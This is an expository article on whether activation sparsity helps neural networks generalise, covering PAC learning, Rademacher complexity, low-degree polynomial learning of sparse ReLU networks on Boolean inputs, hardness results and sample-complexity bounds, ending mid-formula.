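# Activation Sparsity and Generalisation: What the Theory Shows and How Far It Applies to Language Models

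## Activation sparsity and how generalisation is measured

A neural network has sparse activations when each input switches on only a small share of its hidden units, and different inputs switch on different ones. Generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict well on data outside its training set. Learning theory, which proves guarantees about generalisation, offers several ways to study whether sparse activations help. Interest in the question grew out of work on transformers, the networks behind language models. Researchers found transformer layers in which as few as 3 per cent of the units respond to a given input. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) builds on this observation with a formal study of how many examples and how much computing time it takes to learn such networks.

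### Active units in a ReLU layer

A hidden layer passes a vector x of n input numbers to s units. Unit j has a vector of n weights, wⱼ, and a bias, bⱼ. It computes the weighted sum ⟨wⱼ, x⟩, subtracts the bias and applies an activation function to the result. For the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function is σ(z) = max{z, 0}, so positive values pass through unchanged and negative values become zero. A network with one hidden layer then adds up the units' outputs using output weights uⱼ:

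h(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ − bⱼ), for j = 1, …, s

Unit j is active on x when ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ > bⱼ. An inactive unit adds exactly zero to the sum.

An example network has n = 2 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and s = 4 hidden units. Every bias is 1, and the output weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1. On the input (1, −1), the hidden units' weighted sums are 0, 2, −2 and 0. Subtracting the bias leaves −1, 1, −3 and −1, so only unit 2 is active. The table gives the units' outputs on all four possible inputs.

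| Input | Unit 1, weights (1, 1) | Unit 2, weights (1, −1) | Unit 3, weights (−1, 1) | Unit 4, weights (−1, −1) | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network computes the product of its two inputs. Each pair of inputs activates k = 1 of the s = 4 units, and no two pairs activate the same unit. The sparsity is exact because inactive units output zero. Many language models use smoother activation functions that rarely return exactly zero, so their sparsity can only be approximate, meaning that most outputs are small enough to drop with little loss.

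### Dead units, sparse weights and low rank

Every unit in the table has a nonzero entry somewhere in its column, so deleting any of them would change the function. A dead unit would have a column of zeros because no possible input activates it, so an engineer could remove it safely. A unit that stays inactive on all the training data isn't necessarily dead, because a new input may still activate it.

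Weight sparsity means that many connections are zero for every input. The example network has none, since all eight hidden weights and all four output weights are nonzero. For networks with sparse weights, Nong and Ledent (2026) proved in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* that the difference between error on new data and training error is at most of order √(L × (number of nonzero weights) / m), up to logarithms, where L is the number of layers and m is the number of training examples. Setting a dead unit's weights to zero doesn't change the network's behaviour, so the count of nonzero weights can also exclude dead units.

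A weight matrix has low rank when all its rows are combinations of a few rows. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, derived a guarantee for this case in which the number of examples needed grows as width × rank × depth², again up to logarithms. A comparison by Nong and Ledent shows that weight sparsity and low rank don't always occur together. A diagonal matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns has 100 nonzero entries but full rank, so it contributes a factor of 100 to the guarantee based on nonzero weights and a factor of 10,000 (width × rank) to the one based on rank. For a rank-one matrix of the same size with no zero entries, the two factors are reversed.

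Activation sparsity is separate from both weight sparsity and low rank. The hidden outputs in the table form a four-by-four identity matrix, which has the highest possible rank even though each row has only one nonzero entry. Making a network's activations sparser doesn't necessarily reduce the number of nonzero weights or the rank of its weight matrices, so a guarantee that improves with activation sparsity needs its own argument. The existing guarantees for weight sparsity and low rank also establish little about large models. Nong and Ledent acknowledge that theirs is still vacuous for large, deep networks at realistic scale, meaning that the error it allows is no lower than the maximum possible loss.

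### From training error to a number of examples

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. Awasthi and colleagues use half the squared difference between prediction and label. Training error is the average loss over the m training examples, and error on new data is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and error on new data. A model that has memorised its training set can have zero training error and a large gap.

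Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning defines what it means to predict well using two tolerances, an error ε and a failure probability δ. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of functions if, for every distribution under consideration, given m(ε, δ) independent examples, it outputs a predictor with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number m(ε, δ) is the sample complexity. This definition applies to the realisable case, in which some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Agnostic learning drops that assumption and requires only an error within ε of the best the class can achieve.

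Learning takes many more examples in the agnostic case than in the realisable one. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) covers both cases with a single definition and gives the standard rates for yes-or-no predictions, with the number of examples growing as 1/ε in the realisable case and as 1/ε² in the agnostic case. Both rates also depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. The best possible agnostic rate is (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) extends it to functions that may be undefined on some inputs. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the agnostic case needs about 130,000 examples and the realisable case about 1,300, leaving out constants and further logarithms.

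The networks at issue here output real numbers, and for these theorists usually work with Rademacher complexity. Given a sample S of inputs x₁, …, xₘ, attach to each a random sign ζᵢ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class H on that sample is

R_H(S) = E_ζ [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σᵢ ζᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where E_ζ is the average over all the random signs. (For infinite classes the maximum becomes a supremum.) The signs have nothing to do with the inputs. A class that can match them closely can fit noise, and its training error is then weak evidence about new data.

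To illustrate the formula, suppose the four-unit network keeps its hidden units but each output weight can be either 1 or −1, which gives a class of sixteen networks. On a sample that contains each of the four inputs once, some network in the class matches any pattern of signs perfectly, so the complexity is 1. On a sample of 400 examples, with each input appearing 100 times, the best network can only match the majority sign for each input. Among 100 random signs, the majority outnumbers the minority by about 8 on average, so the complexity falls to about 0.08. A class with just one network has complexity zero, because that network's agreement with random signs averages out to zero.

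The proof linking Rademacher complexity to the generalisation gap uses an imaginary second sample of m fresh examples. Error on new data equals the expected average error on this sample, so the gap is the expected difference in average error between two samples from the same distribution. Swapping a training example with its fresh counterpart flips the sign of one term in that difference but does not change the probabilities. Random swaps therefore act as random signs, and the expected size of the largest gap in the class is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses.

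From there it is a short step to a number of examples. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, state the agnostic version as follows. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does, and suppose the complexity of the class is at most U. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network with the lowest training error has an error on new data that exceeds the best in the class by at most

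4U + 2√(log(2/δ) / (2m))

plus a term, as small as one likes, for not minimising the training error exactly. Most complexity bounds shrink with the sample as U = C/√m, with C depending on the class. For an excess of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, C = 1 requires about 4,500 examples and C = 10 about 182,000. Once C is large the requirement grows as C². Any reduction in C that sparsity brings is therefore worth its square in data, and the way C depends on s and k is what researchers try to pin down. Awasthi and colleagues use a similar conversion for squared loss, in which the largest output in the class multiplies the complexity, since squared loss gets steeper as predictions move away from the label.

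### The k-sparsely activated class

The class that Awasthi and colleagues defined, written H(n, s, k), contains every one-hidden-layer ReLU network with n inputs and s hidden units in which at most k units are active on each input that can occur. Guarantees also need a limit on scale, because multiplying a network's output weights by a thousand multiplies its complexity by a thousand too. The restricted class therefore has two further conditions:

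maxⱼ |uⱼ| × maxⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ W and maxⱼ |uⱼ| × maxⱼ |bⱼ| ≤ B

Here ‖wⱼ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The conditions limit products because doubling all the output weights while halving the hidden weights and biases leaves h unchanged, so a limit on either factor alone would not restrict h. If every input has length at most R, each unit contributes at most WR + B to the output and the whole network at most k(WR + B). The four-unit example belongs to the class with k = 1, W = √2 and B = 1.

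The condition on k must also hold for unseen inputs. Li and colleagues make this explicit by fixing the set of inputs before drawing the data. They warn that sparsity on the training set is not enough, because a network could have k active units on every training example and hundreds on the next input.

A network with k active units per input can need more data than a network with only k units, because different inputs can activate different units. The indexing function is one example. Its input is an address of, for example, 3 bits followed by 8 data bits, and its output is the data bit at that address. Awasthi and colleagues build it from 8 hidden units, one per address, with at most one active at a time. Removing any unit makes the network fail on inputs with that unit's address.

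A second construction in the same paper shows that the indexing network's result does not depend on its units having mostly zero weights. In this construction, 10 address bits select one of 1,024 units, and each unit has its own arbitrary weight vector over 100 further bits. The network then amounts to 1,024 unrelated one-unit networks. It has 102,400 freely chosen weights, and each input uses only 100 of them. If an address never appears in the training data, nothing in the data determines its 100 weights. Keeping the other 1,023 units off requires large weights and biases, which increases W and B. With output weights of 1 and those 100-entry vectors at length 1 or less, the full weight vectors have length of about 32 and the biases are 100.

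In some settings, sparsity does force a network to be small. Li and colleagues prove that if all biases are zero and no more than k units are active at any point of a ball centred on the origin, then at most 2k units can contribute to the output. The proof uses a point x in the ball where no contributing unit's weighted sum is zero. Each contributing unit is active at either x or −x, and at most k units are active at each point, so there are at most 2k contributing units. Large enough biases break the argument, because a unit can then be inactive at both x and −x.

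### Fewer examples or less computing

A class has a statistical advantage over another if it takes fewer examples to learn, and a computational advantage if it takes less computing time. The guarantee above for the network with the lowest training error is purely statistical because it includes no efficient method of finding that network.

Parity functions can be learned from few examples, but finding the right one can take a lot of computation. A parity function multiplies together some hidden subset of n bits, each 1 or −1. There are only 2ⁿ subsets, so in the realisable case about log(2ⁿ/δ)/ε examples are enough to single out a good one, or roughly 3,800 for n = 50, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Statistical query algorithms are a broad family that works from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. At any fixed accuracy of those averages, the number of queries they need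 to find the subset grows as 2ⁿ, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 50. An algorithm outside that family can learn noise-free parities efficiently by solving a system of linear equations. Awasthi and colleagues show that networks with a single active unit can compute parities on suitably expanded inputs, so activation sparsity cannot guarantee a computational advantage on every distribution.

Skipping the inactive units of a trained network is a third kind of saving. It reduces the computation needed to run the network but gives no information about learning. It has also been hard to achieve. If 3 per cent of units are active, skipping the rest could in principle make a layer 33 times faster, but Awasthi and colleagues report that no method they surveyed came close to that speedup.

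The remaining question is whether activation sparsity reduces the number of examples needed for learning, the computing time, or neither, and under which assumptions. The answer can depend on whether the limit of k active units holds for every possible input or only for the observed ones, and on whether inactive units output exactly zero. It also depends on the distribution of the inputs. For the class H(n, s, k), the known reductions in computing time assume inputs drawn uniformly from {−1, 1}ⁿ, while sparsity can reduce the number of examples needed under general distributions.

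## Sparse networks on Boolean inputs and low-degree polynomials

The main computational result of Awasthi and colleagues is for inputs drawn uniformly from {−1, 1}ⁿ, where each of the n bits is an independent fair coin flip. On such inputs, a network with few active units is close to a low-degree polynomial that linear regression can find. When k and the weights are small, the running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such algorithm exists for dense networks of the same width.

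### A network as a polynomial

Every function on {−1, 1}ⁿ is a polynomial in which no variable appears with a power above 1, since xᵢ² = 1. Its Fourier expansion is

f(x) = Σ_T f̂(T) χ_T(x), where χ_T(x) is the product of the bits xᵢ with i in T

and T runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the n positions. The coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f(x)χ_T(x) over all inputs. The degree of f is the size of the largest T with a nonzero coefficient. The average of f(x)² equals the sum of the squared coefficients, so dropping every term above degree d causes a mean squared error of exactly Σ f̂(T)² over the sets T with more than d members. This sum is the weight above degree d, and the proof has to show that it is small.

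The four-unit network from the previous section is a convenient test case. It multiplies two bits, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function if −1 stands for "true": the product is −1 exactly when the bits differ. Unit 1 computes σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the other three. On the cube, that makes it equal to a polynomial, and so are the other units:

- unit 1: ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)
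- unit 2: ¼(1 + x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₂)
- unit 3: ¼(1 − x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)
- unit 4: ¼(1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂)

With output weights 1, −1, −1 and 1, the constants and the single-variable terms cancel and x₁x₂ remains, so the network's degree is 2.

The same construction works for any function of p bits that takes the values 1 and −1. It uses 2ᵖ units, one for each setting of the p bits. Each unit's weights equal its setting on those p bits and zero on the other n − p inputs, and its bias is p − 1. If an input disagrees with the setting in e places, the weighted sum minus the bias is 1 − 2e. This is 1 for a match and negative otherwise, so only the matching unit is active, and its output weight is the function's value at that setting. A function that depends on only p of its n variables is called a p-junta. A network with s units and k = 1 can compute any such function on log₂ s variables, with W = √(log₂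 s) and B = log₂ s − 1. With s = 1,024, it can compute any such function of any 10 bits, and the polynomial has degree at most 10 however large n is.

Juntas are a special case because most of their network weights are zero. The theorem has to cover networks in which every unit reads all n bits. Such a network can have nonzero Fourier coefficients at every degree and still have very little Fourier weight at high degrees.

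### What happens when one bit flips

A function with a lot of weight at high degree changes often when its input changes slightly. Parity is the extreme case, since flipping any of its bits reverses the output. The average sensitivity of f measures this:

AS(f) = average over x of Σᵢ ¼(f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))²

The average sensitivity of a function with values 1 and −1 is the average number of input bits whose flip changes the output. It equals Σ |T| f̂(T)², where f̂(T) is the Fourier coefficient for the set of bits T. A parity on p bits therefore has average sensitivity p, and two-bit XOR has average sensitivity 2.

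Awasthi and colleagues bound the average sensitivity of a sparse network by dividing bit flips into those that change the set of active units and those that don't. When the active set stays the same, the network is a linear function whose weight vector is the sum of at most k vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, so the weight vector's length is at most kW. Flipping bit i changes the output by twice the i-th entry of the weight vector. Squaring these changes, dividing by four and adding over all n bits gives at most k²W², which doesn't depend on n.

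Flips that alter the active set can cause larger changes, so the proof requires them to be rare. Each unit is active on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and a flip switches the unit on or off only if it moves the input across that boundary. A half-space that contains half of the cube has average sensitivity of order √n, so a random flip crosses its boundary with probability of order 1/√n. A 2014 lemma by Daniel Kane gives a better bound for smaller half-spaces. If unit j is active on a share pⱼ of inputs, its average sensitivity is at most of order pⱼ√(n log(1/pⱼ)).

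This is where sparsity enters. At most k units are active on any input, so the shares pⱼ add up to at most k, however many units there are. Adding Kane's bound over all s units and dividing by n shows that a random flip alters the active set with probability at most of order

k√(log(s/k)) / √n

For n = 1,000, s = 1,024 and k = 1, the bound is about 8 per cent, leaving out the constant. The junta network on 10 bits is below this, since only 10 of the 1,000 possible flips change its active unit. Without the sparsity condition, each of the s units could be active half the time. The sum would then be of order s/√n, and the bound would be uninformative for s above √n.

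When a flip does alter the active set, the change in output is limited by the size of the outputs themselves. These could be as large as k(W√n + B), but on random bits the positive and negative terms in a weighted sum mostly cancel. Except on a share of inputs below 1/(ns)⁴, the output is at most of order k^1.5 W√(log(ns)) + kB. Squaring this and multiplying by n and by the probability of a change gives the lemma's bound:

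AS(h) is at most of order k⁴W²√n log(ns), plus a term for the biases

Multiplying out the factors gives a bias term of order k³B²√(n log(s/k)) and an extra factor of √(log(s/k)) on the first term. The printed lemma omits the √n in the bias term and the extra logarithmic factor. Neither omission damages the result, because the paper's next bound on the bias part holds with the √n restored, and the extra factor only raises the power of a logarithm in the final degree from 4 to 5.

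### From one flip to many

Average sensitivity equals Σ |T| f̂(T)², so the weight above degree d is at most AS(h)/d. But bringing this bound below ε requires d of order √n/ε, and a polynomial of degree √n has far too many terms for a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The proof gets a lower degree by using noise sensitivity, which measures the effect of flipping many bits at once.

Let y be a copy of x in which each bit flips independently with probability η. The noise sensitivity of f is the average of ¼(f(x) − f(y))², and it equals

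Σ_T ½(1 − (1 − 2η)^|T|) f̂(T)²

Terms of high degree contribute almost half of their weight to the noise sensitivity, while terms of low degree contribute very little. For example, with η = 0.01, a parity on 2 bits has noise sensitivity 0.02 and a parity on 100 bits has 0.43. Every term of degree above 1/(2η) contributes at least (1 − 1/e)/2 of its weight, so the total weight above that degree is at most about 3.2 times the noise sensitivity.

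Awasthi and colleagues bound the noise sensitivity with an argument they attribute to Peres. They assign the n positions at random to r = 1/η buckets and give each bucket a random sign, which multiplies every bit in it. Reversing the sign of one randomly chosen bucket flips each bit with probability 1/r = η, as the noise does. With the original bits and the buckets held fixed, the network is a function of only the r signs. It is still a one-layer ReLU network, and at most k of its units are active for any setting of the signs, because each setting corresponds to a point of the original cube.

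The average sensitivity bound therefore applies to the smaller network, with √r in place of √n. Its weight vectors are somewhat longer than the originals, but random cancellation within the buckets keeps the increase in squared length to a factor of order log(nsr). The noise sensitivity is the average sensitivity divided by r, which is of order √r/r = √η. In full, the bound is

√η × (k⁴W² log²(ns/η) + k³B²√(log s))

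up to a constant. The input dimension n now appears only inside a logarithm. Making this smaller than ε requires η to be of order ε² divided by the square of the bracket, and the degree d = 1/(2η) is the inverse of that.

### Regression on monomials, and its price

If a good polynomial of degree d exists, the learner fits a linear regression to the labels, using every product of at most d input bits as a feature. There are at most about nᵈ such features. This is the low-degree algorithm, which *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces to a 1989 paper by Linial, Mansour and Nisan. Their version instead estimates each coefficient f̂(T) by averaging the label times χ_T over the examples. They used it to learn AC⁰, the functions computed by Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, in quasi-polynomial time.

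For sparse networks, the result is Theorem 8 of the paper. Under the uniform distribution, an algorithm learns the class with weight bound W and bias bound B to error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples and a running time of order

nᵈ k²(W√n + B)² log(1/δ)/ε, where d is of order (k⁸W⁴ log⁴(ns) + k⁶B⁴ log s)/ε²

The exponents of d are twice those in the noise sensitivity bound because of the squaring. The same algorithm also works in the agnostic case, by standard arguments.

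With n = s = 1,000, k = 1, W = 1, ε = 0.1 and the unspecified constant set to 1, d is about 3.6 million and nᵈ is a 1 followed by some 11 million zeros. This leaves out the bias term, which could only raise the total. No polynomial on 1,000 bits needs a degree above 1,000, and the whole cube has only about 10³⁰¹ points, so a table listing the answer for every input would be far smaller than nᵈ. With the other settings unchanged and s = n, the degree falls below n only when n reaches about 220 million. Even a degree of 10, which is enough for the junta network with 1,024 units, would mean 2.6 × 10²³ products of ten bits when n = 1,000.

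The running time depends just as steeply on k, because k⁸ appears in the exponent. If 3 per cent of 1,000 units are active, k is 30 and k⁸ is about 6.6 × 10¹¹. The running time is quasi-polynomial only if k, W and B grow no faster than powers of log(ns), and k grows too fast if it is a constant share of the layer's width. The theorem describes growth rates for very sparse networks.

The number of examples is also much larger than necessary. Regression on nᵈ features uses about nᵈ examples, whereas the same paper's sample bound for general distributions, which ignores computing time, does not contain the exponent d.

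### Dense networks of the same width

The comparison with dense networks is also about growth rates, and it favours sparse networks. A dense network can compute the parity of p bits with about p units. The number of −1s among the bits is a linear function of the input, and parity switches between 1 and −1 each time this number rises by one. A sum of ReLU units with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on can reproduce this alternation. On a typical input about half of the bits are −1, so about half of the units are active.

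A parity on p bits has all its Fourier weight at degree p, so regression on products of fewer than p bits can't detect it. Dense networks with s units can compute parities on about min(n, s) bits, and any statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in min(n, s) to learn them, even under the uniform distribution. With only one active unit per input, the construction above uses 2ᵖ units to compute a parity on p bits, so with s units it can only compute parities on up to log₂ s bits.

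Solving linear equations avoids that bound. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), this method learns noise-free parities under the uniform distribution in polynomial time from order n examples. For algorithms outside the statistical query family, Awasthi and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka, who showed that under widely studied cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can learn general one-layer ReLU networks on the uniform cube in quasi-polynomial time. Sparse networks therefore have a computational advantage on this distribution if those assumptions hold.

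### How much faster an algorithm could be

The junta construction shows that any algorithm that learns networks with s units and one active unit (k = 1) can also learn juntas on log₂ s variables, which appears to be hard. Trying every set of p variables takes time of order nᵖ. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), three decades of work on uniform inputs have reduced this to about n^0.7p and then n^0.6p. With n = 1,000 and p = 10, the better exponent still gives about 10¹⁸ steps. The junta conjecture is that no algorithm achieves n^o(p), where the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of p as p grows. If it is true, no algorithm learns these networks in time n^o(log s), even on uniform inputs.

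Awasthi and colleagues call their running time near-optimal on this basis, but while the algorithm's running time and the lower bound are both quasi-polynomial, their exponents are far apart. When s is comparable to n, substituting the junta network's weights and biases into Theorem 8 gives a degree that grows as roughly the sixth power of a logarithm, whereas the network's true degree is at most log₂ s. The conjecture rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but not a much faster quasi-polynomial one.

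A closely related conjecture concerns detecting a parity on p out of n bits when the labels are noisy, a problem described in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). The conjecture is that detection takes more than n^o(p) time, even with unlimited examples. Small parities are juntas, so this is a second reason to expect an exponent of order log s for the agnostic guarantee.

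### Hard distributions for networks with one active unit

Theorem 8 depends heavily on the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed. Awasthi and colleagues prove that on some other distributions, networks with a single active unit are about as hard to learn as large parities.

Their construction starts from t uniform bits y₁, …, yₜ and a hidden subset S, and assigns a unit to each value a that the sum of the bits in S takes when an even number of them are −1. For four bits these values are 4, 0 and −4. The unit computes

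2σ(½ − (Σ yᵢ − a)²), with the sum over i in S

which is 1 if the sum equals a and 0 otherwise. At most one unit is active, and together the units report whether the number of −1s is even. (The paper lets a run over the even numbers, which is right for bits written as 0 and 1. With bits written as 1 and −1, the values are four apart.)

A ReLU unit takes a linear function of its input, but this expression contains a square. Multiplying out the square gives terms in single bits and products of two bits, so the construction adds the products as extra inputs. The network then has n = t² inputs, on the order of t units, weight vectors of length up to order n^0.75, and biases up to order n. Its inputs are still strings of 1s and −1s, but their distribution is far from uniform because only 2ᵗ of the 2ⁿ possible strings ever occur.

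Any statistical query algorithm for this class needs either a number of queries exponential in √n or averages with exponentially small error. For n = 10,000, there are t = 100 underlying bits, and an algorithm whose averages are accurate to 0.01 needs on the order of 10²⁶ queries. Polynomial regression does no better, because although each extra input is already a product of two bits, which halves the degree of the parity, the remaining degree can still be as high as √n/2.

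As before, noise-free parities can be learned by solving linear equations, so the paper adds a cryptographic argument based on learning with rounding. This problem fixes a secret vector of t integers modulo q. Each example is a random vector of the same kind, together with a coarsened version of its inner product with the secret, modulo q. The task is to predict the coarse value for new vectors. The random vector can be written as a string of bits, and the inner product is then a weighted sum of those bits with at most about q²t possible values. A network with one unit per value, again fed with products of pairs of bits, computes the coarse value with only one unit active. A learner that ran in time polynomial in n, s, W, B and 1/ε would therefore solve learning with rounding in polynomial time, which cryptographers conjecture is impossible.

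Learning with rounding is a problem from lattice cryptography, where an attack found by AI made news in November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices. The group reports no improved attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, or by quantum computers on unstructured ones. The hardness proof uses a version of learning with rounding that lacks this algebraic structure, so the attack gives little reason to doubt the lower bound.

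### Inputs that break the sparsity limit

Theorem 8 assumes that at most k units are active at each point of the cube. Remark 11 relaxes this by allowing exceptions on a share of inputs smaller than one over some fixed polynomial in n and s. The proof treats the exceptional inputs as a third group of flips.

The share of exceptional inputs has to be tiny because each one can add a lot to the sensitivity bound. If all s units are active on an input, the output can reach s(W√n + B), and the bound squares this and multiplies it by n. With n = s = 1,000, W = 1 and no biases, the exceptional inputs can add up to 10¹² times their share. To keep their contribution below 1, their share would have to be under one in a trillion, unless something else limits the number of units active on them.

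The relaxation does help with the network from the previous section in which 10 address bits select one of 1,024 units. The construction multiplies the address weights by 10 to keep all the other units off on every input. A multiplier of about 3.7 is enough if a second unit is allowed to be active on about one input in 100 billion. This reduces the length of the weight vectors from about 32 to about 12 and the biases from 100 to about 37. Since W and B enter the degree as fourth powers, the degree falls by a factor of about 50.

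An average level of sparsity is a much weaker condition than either version. A layer in which 3 per cent of units are active on average may have many inputs that activate 10 per cent, and neither Theorem 8 nor Remark 11 applies to such a layer with k set to the average.

### Other distributions

Inputs are restricted to Boolean values partly because exact sparsity is more limiting when they can be any point in n-dimensional space, as with Gaussian data. At most 2k units can then contribute, as for networks without biases on a ball. Biases don't raise this limit, because far enough from the origin the weighted sums outgrow them. The cube's points all lie at distance √n from the origin, so large biases can keep a unit off at almost all of them. Awasthi and colleagues expect that a rich class of sparse functions on continuous inputs would need unusual distributions.

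On the Boolean cube, the low-degree algorithm doesn't always need uniformly distributed inputs. Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer extended its guarantees to product distributions, in which the bits are independent but not necessarily fair. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) later showed that the algorithm works without modification on a large class of natural distributions, including some that aren't products. It is therefore plausible that Theorem 8 also holds for some non-uniform distributions. It can't hold for all of them, because polynomial regression fails on the expanded parity inputs.

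For arbitrary distributions, the paper leaves open whether sparse networks can be learned faster than the (ns)ⁿ-order time known for general one-layer ReLU networks. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives an algorithm for a related problem, which learns any Boolean function of k half-spaces, under any distribution, in time 2^(√n (log n)^O(k)). It is the first to learn even the intersection of two half-spaces in time 2^o(n). The active region of a ReLU unit is a half-space, so a sparse network with s units depends on s half-spaces, even though only a few contain any given input. Using the algorithm on such a network would therefore mean setting k to s, which puts s in the exponent and loses the benefit of sparsity. The √n in the running time matches the parity lower bound, which suggests that an exponent of that order may be the right target for sparse networks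 too.

### The learner is not gradient descent

The algorithm in Theorem 8 fits a polynomial and uses it as the predictor, without training a network. Its output therefore has no hidden units whose activations could be sparse. Sparsity is used only in the proof, to show that a good polynomial exists. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, learns sparse networks faster than dense ones or finds a sparse network when one fits the data.

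The result also assumes a single hidden layer. The proof relies on the network being linear in its input while the set of active units is fixed, and on each unit being active on a half-space. In a deeper network, later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input, so the regions where their units are active are no longer half-spaces of the original cube. A transformer's feed-forward block has a single hidden layer, but the vectors it receives from earlier layers are real-valued rather than Boolean.

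Some results cover gradient descent, but for different models. In *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training. They prove that starting the biases at a suitable constant keeps the activations sparse throughout training, which allows faster training by reducing the computation in each step. The sparsity comes from the initial biases rather than from a property of the function to be learned.

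The parities behind the hardness results above can also be easy for gradient descent to learn with a different architecture and input distribution. *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* uses units that multiply their inputs instead of adding them, and trains on inputs in which most bits are off. Gradient descent then provably identifies the hidden subset of bits from few examples, in problems with up to 100,000 bits. This is not direct evidence about activation sparsity, because the inputs are sparse and the hidden units are not ReLUs. It does show that computing time depends strongly on how well the architecture, target function and data distribution match.

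## The number of examples needed when few units are active

Polynomial regression on the cube needs uniformly distributed bits and an enormous number of examples. A learner with unlimited computing time can instead search the class H(n, s, k) for the network with the lowest training error, using inputs of length at most R from any distribution. Awasthi and colleagues proved that activation sparsity lowers a bound on the number of examples this learner needs, and in September 2026 Li and colleagues removed the bound's explicit dependence on the input dimension. Both results compare sparse networks with dense ones under the same weight limits. The result of the comparison is different if sparse and dense networks have the same range of outputs.

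### Adding up the active examples

Theorem 19 of Awasthi and colleagues covers networks with one active unit, and its proof extends to k active units. It shows that the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs, is at most of order

(WR + B) × √(snk log(km(R + B))) / √m

For dense networks with the same limits W and B, the standard bound is (WR + B)s/√m.

The proof starts by asking which examples each unit responds to. Let Iⱼ be the set of training examples that activate unit j, and |Iⱼ| its size. Each example activates at most k units, so the sizes of all s sets add up to at most km. When random signs are attached to the examples, those outside Iⱼ add nothing to unit j's agreement with the signs, because the unit outputs zero on them. The signs inside Iⱼ mostly cancel, since a sum of |Iⱼ| random signs typically has size √|Iⱼ|. Unit j can therefore add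 about (WR + B)√|Iⱼ| to the network's total agreement. A sum of square roots is largest when all the terms are equal, so

√|I₁| + … + √|Iₛ| ≤ √(s × km)

Dividing by m gives (WR + B)√(sk/m). In a dense network every unit can be active on all m examples, which makes the sum of square roots s√m.

If s = 10,000, k = 100, WR + B = 1 and there are a million examples, the average unit in the sparse network is active on at most 10,000 examples and contributes about 100, for a total of a million across all units. In the dense network each unit contributes about 1,000, for a total of 10 million. The sparse class therefore matches noise a tenth as well as the dense class. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the complexity, so the sparse class needs a hundredth as many.

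### Where the input dimension comes from

The argument so far assumes the sets Iⱼ are fixed before the signs are drawn. But Rademacher complexity takes a maximum over networks after the signs are drawn, so the best network might use units that are active mainly on examples with sign 1, and those signs would not cancel.

Awasthi and colleagues deal with this by counting the possible sets. A unit's active region is a half-space, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, half-spaces in n dimensions can pick out at most on the order of mⁿ subsets of m examples. For any one subset, the chance that its signs add up to more than t√|Iⱼ| falls exponentially in t². Making this unlikely for all mⁿ subsets requires t² to be of order n log m. The allowance for each unit then rises by a factor of √(n log m), so the bound depends on n.

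This factor can outweigh the gain from sparsity. With n = 1,000 and a million examples, it is about 118, while the gain from sparsity in the example above is a factor of 10. Ignoring logarithms, the bound improves on the dense one only if s is larger than kn. A layer four times as wide as its input meets that condition only if at most three units are active.

Theorem 17 converts the complexity bound into a number of examples of order (WR + B)²ksn/ε², up to logarithms and a term for δ. For squared loss, the paper's conversion multiplies the complexity by the largest possible output, k(WR + B), so the printed count omits a factor of k²(WR + B)². With k = 100 and WR + B = 1, this factor is 10,000. The same conversion multiplies the dense count by a larger factor, s²(WR + B)², so correcting both counts doesn't reverse the comparison.

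Awasthi and colleagues suspected that the input dimension n appears in their bound only because of how they proved it. They conjectured (Conjecture 20) that the complexity is at most (WR + B)√(sk/m), which contains neither n nor a logarithm.

### A bound without the input dimension

Li and colleagues proved the conjecture up to a power of a logarithm. For every sample of m inputs from the set on which the sparsity promise holds, the complexity is at most

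C × WR × min{k, √(sk/m) × log^{3/2}(2m)} + kB/√m

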